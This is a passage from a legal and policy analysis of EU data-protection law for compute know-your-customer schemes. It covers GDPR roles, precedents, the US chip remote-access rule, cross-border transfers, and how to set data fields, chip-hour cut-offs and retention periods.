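The discussion so far has treated the provider as the controller, which it is for account and billing records and for the access logs it keeps for its own security. But it is normally a processor for what customers run on its chips. If a hospital trains a model on patient records in a rented cluster, the hospital decides what the records are used for, and the provider stores and processes them on the hospital's behalf.

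Article 28 GDPR requires a processor to follow the controller's documented instructions unless EU or member state law requires otherwise. In that case, the processor must tell the controller about the legal requirement beforehand, unless that law forbids it on important grounds of public interest. When the service ends, the processor must delete or return the data unless EU or member state law requires it to store them.

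A provider that opened the hospital's training data to see what kind of model the hospital was building would break these rules, because neither good intentions nor an acceptable-use policy would count as an instruction from the hospital. Article 28(10) would also treat the provider as a controller for that inspection, so it would need its own lawful basis. This is another reason, besides trade secrets, for the KYC proposals to exclude code and training data.

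The provider's role is harder to determine for job logs. It needs some of them to allocate chips and prevent intrusions, which makes it a controller for those logs. It may also keep detailed logs for the customer as part of the service, and it is a processor for those. The same entry can belong to both sets. Under the GDPR, the provider's role depends on who actually decides the purpose and essential means of the processing, whatever the contract says. If the provider monitors a customer using logs it keeps on that customer's behalf, it becomes a controller for that use.

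Egan and Heim want providers to look into the details of anyone to whom a customer sublets its compute, but a data centre that sells through a reseller may know only the reseller. The reseller keeps the account records of the people behind the workload. If a statute imposed the identification duty on the data centre alone, the data centre would have to collect data from people with whom it has no relationship, even though the reseller already holds much of that data.

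### Three laws that already require identification

European legislatures have previously ordered private companies to identify their customers. The European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation (Regulation 2024/1624) is the strictest example. It covers banks, crypto firms and various other businesses, and most of it applies from 10 July 2027. The Digital Services Act of 2022 requires online marketplaces to identify the traders who sell to consumers through them. The NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law also passed in 2022, requires companies that register internet domain names to keep a database of who holds them.

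The table compares the fields. The fields for bank customers come from Article 22 of the regulation, which covers identifying and verifying customers and beneficial owners.

| | Anti-Money Laundering Regulation | Digital Services Act, Article 30 | NIS2, Article 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who identifies whom | Banks and other listed businesses identify customers and their beneficial owners | Online marketplaces identify traders | Domain registries and registrars identify domain holders |
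| Data about a person | All names, place and date of birth, nationalities, residence; national identity and tax numbers in some cases | Name, address, phone, e-mail, identity document or electronic identification, payment account | Name, e-mail, phone; contact details of the domain's administrator, if different |
| Data about a company | Legal form, name, registered office, legal representatives, registration and tax numbers where available | The same contact and payment details, plus any trade register entry | The same contact details |
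| Checks | Verification against documents or reliable independent sources | Best efforts to confirm that the details are reliable and complete | Published procedures for verifying the data |
| Retention | Five years after the relationship ends; authorities can extend this by up to five more in particular cases | Six months after the contract ends, then deletion | No fixed period |

None of these laws covers the rental of AI chips as such. A cloud company is not a bank, and renting servers to businesses does not make it a consumer marketplace. NIS2 does apply to many cloud and data centre companies, but its identification duty concerns only domain names.

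They are still useful precedents, because each creates the kind of obligation that Article 6(1)(c) requires. Recital 109 of NIS2 explicitly describes the processing of registration data as a legal obligation within the meaning of the GDPR, so registrars don't have to argue about which lawful basis applies. The drafter of a compute law could use the same wording, though it would not make a disproportionate duty lawful.

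Egan and Heim would collect personal details about key staff and owners, following the banking model. Banks need these details because criminals hide money behind front companies, and investigators are trying to find the true owner. If a European scheme aims to learn which companies train the largest models, the trader details in the Digital Services Act would provide most of the information it needs. Beneficial ownership matters when the aim is to enforce sanctions or to uncover a foreign military behind a shell company. A legislature that copies the banking fields should therefore also adopt the aim of identifying hidden owners, and show that AI developers present a comparable problem.

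Identifying owners is also easier to justify than publishing who they are. In *WM and Sovim* (2022), joined cases C-37/20 and C-601/20, the Court of Justice considered an EU rule that opened national registers of beneficial owners to the public. Anyone could look up an owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence and the extent of their interest in the company. Two challengers in Luxembourg, including the company Sovim, had sought to restrict access to information about beneficial owners.

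The Court declared the rule on public access invalid. It accepted that fighting money laundering can justify even serious interference with Articles 7 and 8 of the Charter, but objected that the rule let an unlimited number of people learn about an owner's finances and pass the information on. An earlier version of the directive had limited access to people with a legitimate interest. The Commission explained that "legitimate interest" was hard to define, but the Court replied that this difficulty did not justify giving everyone access. The ruling left the registers and the authorities' access to them in place.

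The EU went back to restricting access to ownership data. McIntyre notes that the 2024 anti-money-laundering directive recognises that journalists, civil society organisations and others may have a legitimate interest in seeing it. Proposals for a public register of large compute users should take the same approach. The register could list companies and their total usage, but only specified authorities should have access to records of the companies' owners and engineers.

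### Drafting the obligation

A compute KYC statute would have to do more than authorise providers to cooperate. To supply a ground under Article 6(1)(c) and satisfy Article 6(3), it would need at least the following provisions:

- A duty to identify customers and record specified usage, addressed to a defined class of providers and resellers and tied to a threshold. A power for the regulator to request whatever records exist would not be enough.
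- A stated purpose narrow enough to test, such as checking whether developers have made the notifications that Article 52 of the AI Act requires. "Ensuring the safety of AI" would leave a court with nothing to measure the data against.
- A closed list of fields for companies and, separately, for individuals, with a reason for each personal field and a fixed storage period.
- A clause that makes the provider the controller for the records it must keep. The GDPR allows a law to designate the controller when it determines the purposes and means of the processing.
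- A decision about customer workloads. If the legislature wants providers to inspect something they hold as processors, it must order them to depart from the customer's instructions, and state whether they may warn the customer first.
- The names of the authorities that receive the records, and of the law that gives each of them its own ground.

The EU would also need the competence to pass such a law. It based the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which concerns the internal market. A regulation that replaced diverging national rules for cloud companies could probably use the same article. A scheme aimed only at national security would be harder to base on Article 114, because the treaties leave national security to the member states.

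The legislature should decide what collection is proportionate before it fixes the list of data fields. Company names and usage totals may be enough to find large training runs. The case for collecting personal data is stronger when the regulator needs to know who controls a customer, or whom to call when a training run has to stop.

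## Complying with American compute rules from a European data centre

The EU has no compute KYC law, but since 19 November 2026 some European operators have had to screen customers because of an American rule. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls for the US Commerce Department, requires a licence for advanced AI chips in any data centre worldwide that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. How EU law treats the rule must again be inferred from general provisions.

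### How the rule reaches Europe

American export controls continue to apply after a chip's first sale, including when someone resells it abroad or transfers it within a foreign country. Since November 2023, exporting advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed country has required a licence, wherever the company is located. The list consists of countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Hong Kong, plus Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed the requirement on 31 May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* (2026).

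A Chinese group therefore already needed a licence to put these chips in its own European data centre. But it could rent the same chips from a European company, because BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power through the cloud was not an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes the new rule as narrowing that position.

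The rule can affect a European operator in three situations. When an operator buys chips, the seller needs a licence if it knows the operator will use them to serve such customers above the threshold. When an operator starts serving such customers with chips it already has, the operator may need a licence, even if it took no part in the original export. An operator that was already serving them before the rule appeared has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

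Ignorance offers little protection, because "knowledge" in American export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the authorities can infer this awareness from a deliberate failure to look. Buying servers assembled in Europe doesn't help either. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule covers American chips even when they are built into a foreign product, however small their share of its value.

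### Converting the threshold into chips

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of aggregate "total processing performance" (TPP). TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate at its theoretical peak, adjusted for the precision of the calculation:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Dividing the threshold of 12,000,000 by 15,800 gives roughly 760 chips, or 95 servers with eight chips each. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them reach the threshold.

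TPP is a rate, whereas the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a total. Reaching that total in 90 days takes about 6,000 H100s by the estimate used earlier, so a customer with 760 would need almost two years. The American rule therefore covers customers much smaller than those the European Commission is concerned with. It also covers companies that only run finished models, because it depends on how much capacity a customer can use.

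The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, meaning sites networked to share resources and balance workloads as one system. An operator with 400 H100s in Finland and 400 in Portugal could exceed it if the sites are linked. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators with several sites consider serving customers from listed countries on separate infrastructure. A cautious operator would also count all those customers together against the threshold, because the rule's introduction refers to "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another, which leaves unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all of them combined.

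### What the operator has to find out

Suppose a company in Frankfurt rents 900 H100s to the German subsidiary of a Chinese carmaker. That is about 14.2 million TPP, so the licence requirement applies unless the work is exempt. The operator can establish this from a chip count and the carmaker's published group structure, without knowing who the subsidiary's engineers are. An independent German company would not need a licence merely because all its engineers were Chinese citizens, since the test is based on headquarters and parent companies.

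The duty to investigate is wider than the test for a licence. BIS requires "robust due diligence" on customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by "persons" in the listed countries, a term that can include individuals. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) had already advised chip exporters in June to trace customers' ultimate beneficial owners, wherever the customers operate.

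| Question | Likely evidence | Does it concern people? |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the customer's headquarters? | Trade register | No, unless the customer is a sole trader |
| Where is its ultimate parent's headquarters? | Group accounts, shareholder records | Usually not |
| Does anyone in a listed country own or control it? | Beneficial ownership records | Yes, if the owner is an individual |
| Is it renting for somebody else? | Contract, reseller's declaration | Only through named contacts or individual end users |
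| How much capacity can it use? | Chip counts | No, if totalled by company |
| Is the work exempt? | Customer's declaration | Only through the signatory |

The last question arises because the rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for an online shop or posts for a social network. If the Chinese carmaker were an online retailer, the Frankfurt operator might not need a licence. But the operator would have to know what its customer was running, and because it is normally a processor for its customers' workloads, it can't simply open them to check. A signed declaration from the customer is safer evidence, supported if necessary by company-level usage figures.

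### The 2024 proposal for American clouds

An earlier American proposal would have required companies to collect much more personal data. In January 2024 the Commerce Department published draft rules requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) lists the data as names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers, IP addresses and the identity of beneficial owners. The draft also covered resellers, so a European firm selling American cloud capacity would have had to collect the same details. Companies would have had to keep identity records for at least two years after a customer last used or closed an account.

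When a foreign customer arranged to train a large model, the cloud company would also have told the Commerce Department how much computing power the run would use, when it would start and finish, and how the customer protected its systems. That would have given the US government regular reports on European AI developers. A group of French AI experts warned President Macron about the risks to privacy and trade secrets, and thought the scheme could reinforce American dominance.

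The department meant to issue final rules by the end of 2024 but does not appear to have done so. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that called for the reports on training runs. The identification duty rested on a separate order from Trump's first term, so the department could still impose it. Until it does, no American or European law requires an operator to keep identity records for the two years set out in the draft.

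### Screening customers under the GDPR

The Frankfurt operator needs a lawful basis for any personal data it collects in its screening. The American rule does not provide one, because a legal obligation counts as a lawful basis only if it comes from EU or member state law, so the operator has to rely on legitimate interests.

The Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, set a helpful precedent in 2006. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law passed after the Enron scandal, required companies listed in the United States to set up channels for complaints about their accounts, and their European subsidiaries had to decide whether they could lawfully run them. The Working Party refused to treat the Act as a legal obligation, since foreign rules could then easily circumvent European ones. But it accepted that a company could have a legitimate interest in running such a channel, provided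 there were adequate safeguards.

*Meta Platforms* does not rule this out, because screening serves the compute provider's own interests as well as helping the authorities. The provider's business depends on its supply of chips, and it screens customers so that it can lawfully keep buying and using those chips. It also screens customers to avoid penalties, which under American export law can reach twice the value of the transaction.

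Under European data protection law, an operator may process only the personal data it needs for this screening. An operator whose linked sites contain fewer than 760 H100s, or the equivalent, cannot cross the threshold and has no obvious need to screen anyone for this purpose. A larger one can begin with trade registers, which show where most customers and their parent companies are based, and add up the capacity it provides to those from listed countries. It should ask about individuals only when corporate records leave ownership or control unclear. Even then, the owner's country of residence and share of the company will usually be enough, and the operator has no evident need for a birth date under the American rule.

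Identifying a customer's owners may be difficult, because the EU's ownership registers are open mainly for combating money laundering and terrorist financing. So an operator checking compliance with American chip controls will probably have to ask the customer. Article 14 GDPR then requires the operator to tell the owners, normally within a month, that it holds their data, and they can object.

### When an American authority asks for the records

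Giving a foreign government the results of customer screening is a separate legal issue from the screening itself. Under Article 48 GDPR, a foreign court judgment or administrative decision that requires a company to disclose personal data can be recognised or enforced in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement. Disclosure may still be lawful without such an agreement, because Article 48 leaves the GDPR's other grounds for transfer intact.

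The EDPB finalised its Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 in June 2025. Under them, a company that receives a foreign demand for personal data needs a lawful basis under Article 6 for disclosing the data and a ground under Chapter V for sending them out of the EU, and the demand itself does not count as either.

The mutual legal assistance agreement between the EU and the United States, in force since 2010, is of limited use here. It lets American administrative agencies ask for help when they are investigating conduct with a view to criminal prosecution or referral to prosecutors. BIS could use the agreement if it suspected a European operator of smuggling chips, but not for routine licensing, because the agreement excludes matters in which the agency expects no prosecution or referral.

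Without an agreement, the operator would have to rely on its own interest in avoiding American penalties. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor considered a similar argument in 2019 about the CLOUD Act, an American law that lets prosecutors demand data held abroad by companies under American jurisdiction. They concluded that the rights of the people concerned would override the company's interest in avoiding sanctions. Regulators might be more lenient about the names of two shareholders, since CLOUD Act demands can cover the contents of someone's e-mail account, but the operator can't rely on that.

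A licence application is harder to classify, but Article 48 probably does not cover it. The article concerns decisions "requiring" disclosure, and BIS does not order the Frankfurt operator to apply. The operator applies to keep the carmaker as a customer, and could instead reduce the carmaker's capacity to below 12,000,000 TPP. The operator must still satisfy Article 6 and Chapter V for any personal data in the application.

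How much personal data an application will contain depends on what BIS asks for. Its January 2026 policy on selling certain chips to China gives some idea. The Federal Register text requires the buyer to have "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* adds that the applicant must describe those procedures and list intended remote users in countries such as Belarus, China and Cuba. If BIS wanted a similar list from European data centres, most entries would presumably be companies, but including a contact person for each would add personal data.

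### Sending personal data across the Atlantic

Chapter V of the GDPR applies whenever a company covered by the regulation sends personal data to a recipient outside the European Economic Area or gives that recipient remote access to the data. The usual legal grounds for such transfers suit private recipients better than they suit the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

The simplest way to transfer personal data out of the EU is under an adequacy decision, by which the European Commission recognises under Article 45 that a country protects data well enough. The 2023 decision for the United States, known as the Data Privacy Framework, covers only organisations that have signed up to it. A chip supplier might have signed up, but the scheme is for companies and does not cover a disclosure to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The EU's General Court upheld the decision in *Latombe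 v Commission* (2025), T-553/23, and the applicant has appealed.

If the supplier has not signed up, the operator can use the Commission's standard contractual clauses under Article 46. These bind the supplier to protect the data and to challenge any government demand that it has reasonable grounds to consider unlawful, but a government agency is not going to sign them. Companies in the same group are not exempt, so the same two tests apply when an American parent receives the demand and asks its European subsidiary for the file.

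That leaves the exceptions in Article 49. The one for legal claims looks most promising, because Recital 111 extends it to procedures before regulatory bodies, and under the EDPB's 2018 guidelines it can cover seeking approval for a merger, which is fairly similar to applying for an export licence. But the transfer must be occasional and necessary for a procedure that actually exists. A single application naming a controlling shareholder might qualify, but a monthly customer report or a file sent in case BIS opens an investigation would not.

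The exception for important reasons of public interest applies only if EU law or the law of the member state concerned recognises the interest. American national security does not meet that condition by itself.

In many cases the operator can avoid the problem. A supplier that wants reassurance before delivering chips can accept a certificate stating that the operator provides no more than a given amount of TPP to companies from listed countries. The operator keeps the evidence in Europe, and the only personal data in the certificate is the signature.

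### Company records and the Data Act

Most of the information BIS would want is about companies, so the GDPR does not protect it. Article 32 of the Data Act, an EU regulation that has applied since September 2025, partly fills the gap. It requires providers of cloud and similar services to take adequate measures to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU where that access would conflict with EU or national law. The article covers any non-personal data such a provider holds, so it should cover chip counts and usage totals as well as customers' files. It may not cover an operator that only leases space for a customer's own servers.

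The conflict requirement matters because Article 32 does not make all company data confidential. If the carmaker has announced that it rents 900 chips in Frankfurt, telling BIS the same thing probably creates no conflict. But several months of a developer's usage data could reveal to rivals when it will release its next model, and that data may be a trade secret that EU law protects.

As with Article 48, a foreign order to hand over such data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement. Without one, if complying would risk a conflict with EU or national law, the provider may comply only on three conditions. The foreign legal system must require the order to be reasoned, proportionate and specific, for instance by linking it to particular suspects or infringements. A court there must be able to review the provider's objections. That court must also have the power to take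 account of interests that EU law protects.

An order for the records of one company suspected of evading chip controls might meet these conditions, but a request for every customer's usage would probably not be specific enough. Judicial review is also a problem, because Congress has exempted most BIS decisions on export controls from the statute people normally use to challenge American agencies in court. A company can contest a subpoena when the government asks a judge to enforce it, so a subpoena is easier to reconcile with Article 32 than an informal demand backed by a threat to withhold future chips.

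The provider can ask the competent national authority for an opinion on whether the conditions are met. If they are, the provider must hand over the minimum data the request permits. It must also tell the customer beforehand, unless the request serves law enforcement and secrecy is needed to protect the investigation.

### The case for complying and the case against

The operator's best case starts with the fact that it can comply using little information about individuals. It can usually find a customer's headquarters and parent company in public records, and it needs no telemetry about individual engineers. Where it does look at owners, those people already expect banks to ask who they are. The EU's "blocking statute", which forbids companies to comply with certain foreign laws, mainly American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, does not list the chip controls. The operator also has few alternatives,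 since it cannot easily replace American chips. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements, so European governments have something to lose too.

The strongest argument against the operator is that the same reasoning would justify screening for any powerful government. If the threat of a penalty creates a legitimate interest, a foreign legislature can obtain screening in Europe by making the penalty large enough. The Working Party feared this kind of circumvention in 2006. "Robust" due diligence also has no obvious limit. An operator that asks too little risks its chip supply, so it will be tempted to collect passports and home addresses to be safe. The people concerned had no say in the rule, and a start-up could lose its compute because a cautious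 operator objected to where one of the start-up's investors lived.

The operator has the stronger argument on company checks, because almost none of the objections apply to a trade register entry. The objections carry more weight against a provider that demands identity documents from every customer's shareholders, and they seem decisive against one that routinely sends those documents to the US government.

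An international agreement would make the exchange of records more legally secure, because it could provide the basis that Article 48 GDPR and Article 32 of the Data Act call for. Allison and Triolo proposed that AI developers report to their own governments, which would share selected information under agreed criteria, while cloud companies would only confirm that the reports had been made. An agreement of this kind would also have to respect the Charter. In Opinion 1/15, the Court of Justice stopped the EU in 2017 from concluding an agreement with Canada on airline passenger data because several of its terms were incompatible with fundamental rights.

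## Fixing the purpose, the data fields and the retention period

The Frankfurt operator can screen its customers with little personal data because the American rule defines the target as companies from certain countries with access to more than a certain amount of computing power. A European compute KYC law would need an equally definite target. Under the GDPR, whether data is necessary depends on the purpose of processing it, so nobody can judge a list of fields or a storage period until the legislature has settled that purpose.

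For example, finding large training runs doesn't require a log entry showing that an engineer started a job at 2 a.m. A provider investigating a break-in from that night does need the entry, but perhaps only for a few weeks.

### Specified, explicit and legitimate

Under Article 5(1)(b) GDPR, a controller may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". A purpose is specified if it is precise enough to show which uses fall outside it. It is explicit if the controller states it clearly enough for the people concerned and the authorities to understand it the same way. It is legitimate if it has a lawful basis and complies with other rules, such as employment law. The controller must meet all three conditions by the time it collects the data.

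The Article 29 Working Party's 2013 opinion on purpose limitation gave "IT-security purposes" and "future research" as examples of purposes that are usually too vague without more detail. "AI safety" is vaguer than either, because it is hard to think of a record that couldn't serve it. A customer's training data might reveal a dangerous capability, and an engineer's login from abroad might reveal a spy. The purpose also has no end, since a provider can never conclude that AI is now safe and delete the records.

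A workable purpose clause would be "finding training runs above 10^25 FLOP that were not notified". A court can ask whether each data field helps to count the FLOP, identify the developer or compare the result with the notifications the Commission has received. Once the regulator has matched a run to a notification, it no longer needs the record for this purpose.

The clause would be more accurate if it referred to runs for which a notification under Article 52 is "due and missing". The AI Act's duties concern models placed on the EU market, so an American developer that trains a model in Frankfurt for use only in the United States probably doesn't have to notify anyone.

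A law can have several purposes if it states each one and gives it its own data fields and retention period. The choice of purposes also matters because the Court of Justice ranks the aims that can justify retaining telecoms data and allows more intrusive retention for more important ones.

### Reusing records the provider already has

Providers already hold billing and access records, so much of compute monitoring would reuse this data for a new purpose. The leading judgment on such reuse is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), C-77/21.

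Digi, a Hungarian internet and television company, had a server failure in April 2018. It copied the details of about a third of its private customers into a new database to run tests and correct errors, then forgot to delete the copy. Nearly 18 months later, an "ethical hacker" told Digi he had got in and sent a line from the test database as proof. The breach affected about 322,000 people. The Hungarian data protection authority fined Digi 100 million forints, about €248,000, and found that failing to delete the copy had directly allowed the breach, according to Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*.

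The Court held that copying data into a second database is "further processing", even within the same company. If the new purpose differs from the original one, and neither consent nor legislation covers it, the controller has to check that the two are compatible. Article 6(4) lists five factors:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context in which the controller collected the data, especially its relationship with the person
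- the nature of the data, especially whether they are sensitive
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation

In the Court's view, these factors reflect the need for a specific, logical and sufficiently close link between the original purpose and the later use, and they keep that use within what customers can legitimately expect. Digi's tests seemed to qualify, because errors in a subscriber database can disrupt the service that subscribers pay for. But Digi broke the separate rule on storage limitation by keeping the copy after the tests had ended, and the Court considered it irrelevant that Digi had forgotten to delete it.

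A compute provider that uses login records to find out why it overcharged a customer is in much the same position as Digi was when it ran its tests. If the provider searches the same records for undeclared training runs on a government's behalf, the link to the original purpose is much weaker. The search does not help deliver the service the customer bought, engineers would not expect it, and it could lead to a report to a regulator. Replacing names with codes would add a safeguard but leave these problems in place, so the search would probably fail the compatibility test. The test generally does not apply to company-level usage totals, because they are rarely personal data.

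Legislation can remove the need for a compatibility check. Article 6(4) dispenses with it where the reuse is based on an EU or national law that is necessary and proportionate for one of the aims in Article 23, such as public security. Legal scholars disagree about which provision of the GDPR empowers member states to pass such laws (Mikiver and Siitam, 2024, *Data-driven Public Administration and the GDPR*). A careful drafter would therefore state that providers must reuse their billing and access records, name the public aim, and include the details that Article 23(2) requires, such as the categories of data, the storage periods and the safeguards against abuse. If another authority later wants the records for a different aim, that is again further processing and needs its own justification.

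The GDPR makes it easier to reuse personal data for statistics. It does not treat this reuse as incompatible with the original purpose, provided there are suitable safeguards. A government that only wants to know how much compute the country uses for AI could get the figure this way, but it could not then use the underlying data to take action against a particular person.

### The Latvian car advertisements

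The data minimisation principle in Article 5(1)(c) also binds governments that ask companies for data. The Court of Justice applied it to a tax authority in *SIA "SS" v Valsts ieņēmumu dienests* (2022), C-175/20.

SS ran a Latvian website for classified advertisements. On 28 August 2018 the tax authority asked it to restore access to the identification numbers of all the vehicles on the site, and to supply information about every passenger car advertised between 14 July and 31 August. SS had until 3 September to comply, according to Horten's *EU judgment Tax authorities must comply with GDPR in connection with controls*. The authority also wanted to keep receiving the data, either through open-ended access or in monthly batches. It wanted to find out which advertisers might be breaking the law and, as Mikiver and Siitam point out, was not investigating a specific offence.

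This case may be the closest the Court has come to ruling on compute monitoring. A public authority wanted an online company's customer records in bulk to look for people who had failed to declare something. Wahl (2022), in *CJEU Rules on Scope of GDPR for Tax Authority Requests*, considers the judgment relevant to requests by public authorities in general.

The Court did not forbid the request, but it did set conditions. *Information requested by the tax authorities* (2022), a summary by the Belgian law firm Eubelius, lists them. The authority and the company are both controllers, and each must comply with Article 5. The request must state its specific purpose. The authority may not ask for personal data in a general and indiscriminate manner if it does not need them, and it must be able to show that it limited both the amount of data and the period they cover to what is strictly necessary.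 The Court left it to the Latvian judges to decide whether the tax authority had done so.

The judgment is less clear about how detailed the underlying statute must be. Mikiver and Siitam read it as suggesting that a general power may be enough if each request gives full reasons, and that collection without an end date is not unlawful in itself. They still think the legislature should set detailed limits before an authority screens large numbers of people for possible offenders. Following their advice would be safer for a drafter, because a detailed statute satisfies either reading of the judgment.

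A compute regulator that demanded every customer's job logs each month would be making the same kind of request as the Latvian tax authority. But the regulator can exclude customers that have used too few chip-hours to complete a very large training run, and it can do so before it collects anything. The tax authority could not narrow its request this way, because any advertisement might conceal undeclared income.

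The Court was stricter with a private company in *Mousse* (2025), C-394/23. SNCF Connect, which sells French rail tickets online, made customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame". The company argued that it needed the title for some services, such as night trains and help for passengers with disabilities. The Court ruled that this did not justify collecting the title from everyone, including people who travel by day and need no help. By the same reasoning, a few doubtful shell companies would not justify collecting the birth dates of every customer's owners.

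### Which fields each purpose needs

The table applies minimisation to three purposes that a compute law might have. Its entries are inferred from the cases above, and "yes" means only that the field has a plausible use.

| Field | Detecting large training runs | Enforcing export controls | Investigating an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company name, registration number | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use, by company | Yes | Number and type; hours rarely | Yes, for the period concerned |
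| Traffic between machines, power draw | Only above a cut-off, to tell training from other work | No | If it helps to reconstruct events |
| Headquarters and parent company | To add up a group's accounts | Yes | Rarely |
| Name of a contact person | One | One | One |
| Owners' names, countries and shares | Only if a customer seems to be splitting its work | Only if company records leave control unclear | Rarely |
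| Birth dates, home addresses, identity documents | No | Only to tell apart people with the same name | Only if the account holder's identity is in doubt |
| User names, login times, IP addresses | No | Rarely; the country is usually enough | Yes, for the accounts and days concerned |
| Code, training data, model settings | No | No | Only under a specific order |

Detecting large training runs requires the least personal data, because the developer is a company and the evidence is the amount of compute used. Even when an IP address from a certain country is a warning sign under export controls, the provider can record the country and discard the address.

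Investigations are the hardest purpose to provide for. After someone steals a model or uses rented chips for a cyberattack, one account's login records may be the most useful evidence. Nobody knows in advance which account that will be, so a law that gives "investigating incidents" as its purpose can seem to justify keeping everyone's records. The legislature can limit this by defining "incident" and by relying on the access logs that providers already keep for their own security.

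### Turning FLOP into chip-hours

A law that aims to find training runs above 10^25 FLOP needs a cut-off that providers can apply to their billing records. The conversion is

chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

At 40% utilisation, meaning 40% of the H100's 16-bit peak of about 989 trillion operations per second, 10^25 FLOP takes

10^25 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 7 million chip-hours

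A customer could reach this with about 3,250 chips in 90 days or about 800 chips in a year. Either way, it would pay $14 million at the illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Heim and colleagues' estimate implies 13 million chip-hours, which corresponds to utilisation of only about 22%.

| Chip and precision | Utilisation | Chip-hours for 10^25 FLOP |
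|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 22% | 13 million |
| H100, 16-bit | 40% | 7 million |
| H100, 8-bit | 40% | 3.5 million |
| B200, 16-bit | 40% | 3.1 million |
| H100, 16-bit | 100% | 2.8 million |

A statute would work better if it fixed the threshold in FLOP and let the regulator publish a cut-off in chip-hours for each type of chip. A statutory cut-off of 13 million hours would miss the most efficient developers, who are probably the ones a regulator most wants to know about, and it would go out of date with the next generation of chips. The last row gives a lower limit of 2.8 million chip-hours, because no customer can reach 10^25 FLOP with 16-bit arithmetic on H100s in less time than that.

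#### How many customers a cut-off would catch

A cut-off of 7 million chip-hours a year would apply to very few customers. A provider with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours a year, so at most 12 customers could reach the cut-off, and only by using nearly all its capacity. A provider with fewer than about 800 H100s could not have any customers that large. A university group that ran 64 chips all year would use about 560,000 chip-hours, or 8% of the cut-off.

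Some customers above the cut-off would not be training anything. A company that runs a chatbot on 1,000 H100s uses 8.8 million chip-hours a year without coming close to triggering a notification duty. The cut-off therefore produces a short list of customers, and the provider would have to ask them what they are doing, or look at the traffic between their machines, before anybody drew conclusions. The provider would not need to look more closely at anyone else, which is the strongest argument that such a law can satisfy data minimisation.

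#### Splitting the work

The cut-off is easy to evade if the provider applies it to each account separately. A developer could train a model under one account, save it half-finished and continue under another. Two accounts with 3.5 million chip-hours each would be enough to reach 10^25 FLOP without either crossing the 7 million cut-off.

The legislature could lower the cut-off to 1 million chip-hours, so that the developer would need at least eight accounts to stay below it. But up to 87 customers of the 10,000-chip provider could then exceed it, and most of them would be of no interest. It seems better for the provider to add up the chip-hours of all accounts that share a company, parent company or payer, which it can usually do without personal data.

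Developers could still split a training run in two ways. One is to move from one provider to another, so that neither sees the whole run. Providers could share information with one another, as Egan and Heim propose, and could also send a regulator the monthly totals of their larger corporate customers for the regulator to add up. The other is to rent through shell companies that appear unrelated, in which case the provider may need to know who owns them. This is the best argument for collecting owners' names in a law about training runs, but it supports asking only when accounts show signs of belonging together, such as consecutive runs of similar size.

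EU law requires a limit on fundamental rights to be suitable for its aim, so critics could fairly say that a measure so easy to evade does not justify any intrusion. This objection is weak against company totals, which intrude on almost nobody. It is much stronger against a general duty to identify owners, because a developer willing to use shell companies may also be willing to name false owners.

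### How long to keep the records

Evidence about storage periods comes mainly from telecoms. *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*, a 2026 briefing for the European Parliament by Mildebrath and González Vidal, reports figures from the European Commission's 2011 evaluation of the old Data Retention Directive. About 90% of the data the police requested were six months old or less when they first asked for access, and about 70% were three months old or less.

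These figures support short retention periods, but they partly reflect the storage rules, since the police cannot obtain what a company has deleted. A 2020 study for the Commission found that investigators mostly asked for data up to a year old in countries with mandatory retention, and for data three to six months old in countries without it. Only Estonia and Germany could break down their requests by the age of the data. Investigators want longer periods for fraud, cybercrime and child abuse material, which often come to light late.

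European governments have drawn different conclusions from this experience about how long to retain data. Most support about a year. Italy in effect keeps telephone and internet traffic data for six years for investigations of terrorism and organised crime, while the German government has proposed three months for IP addresses.

The differences between training runs and telephone calls suggest a longer retention period. A call is over in minutes, but a training run takes months, so the records of its first day may be three months old when it ends. A customer with 800 chips would need a year to reach the threshold, so a provider that deleted its totals after six months would never notice that the customer had reached it. The developer may also release the model long after training it, and any harm may come later still.

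But the records that have to last are the company totals, to which the GDPR's storage limit generally does not apply. A law could require providers to keep monthly totals for several years and still set short periods for personal data:

- The name of a contact person can go when the company stops being a customer, or earlier if someone else takes over the job.
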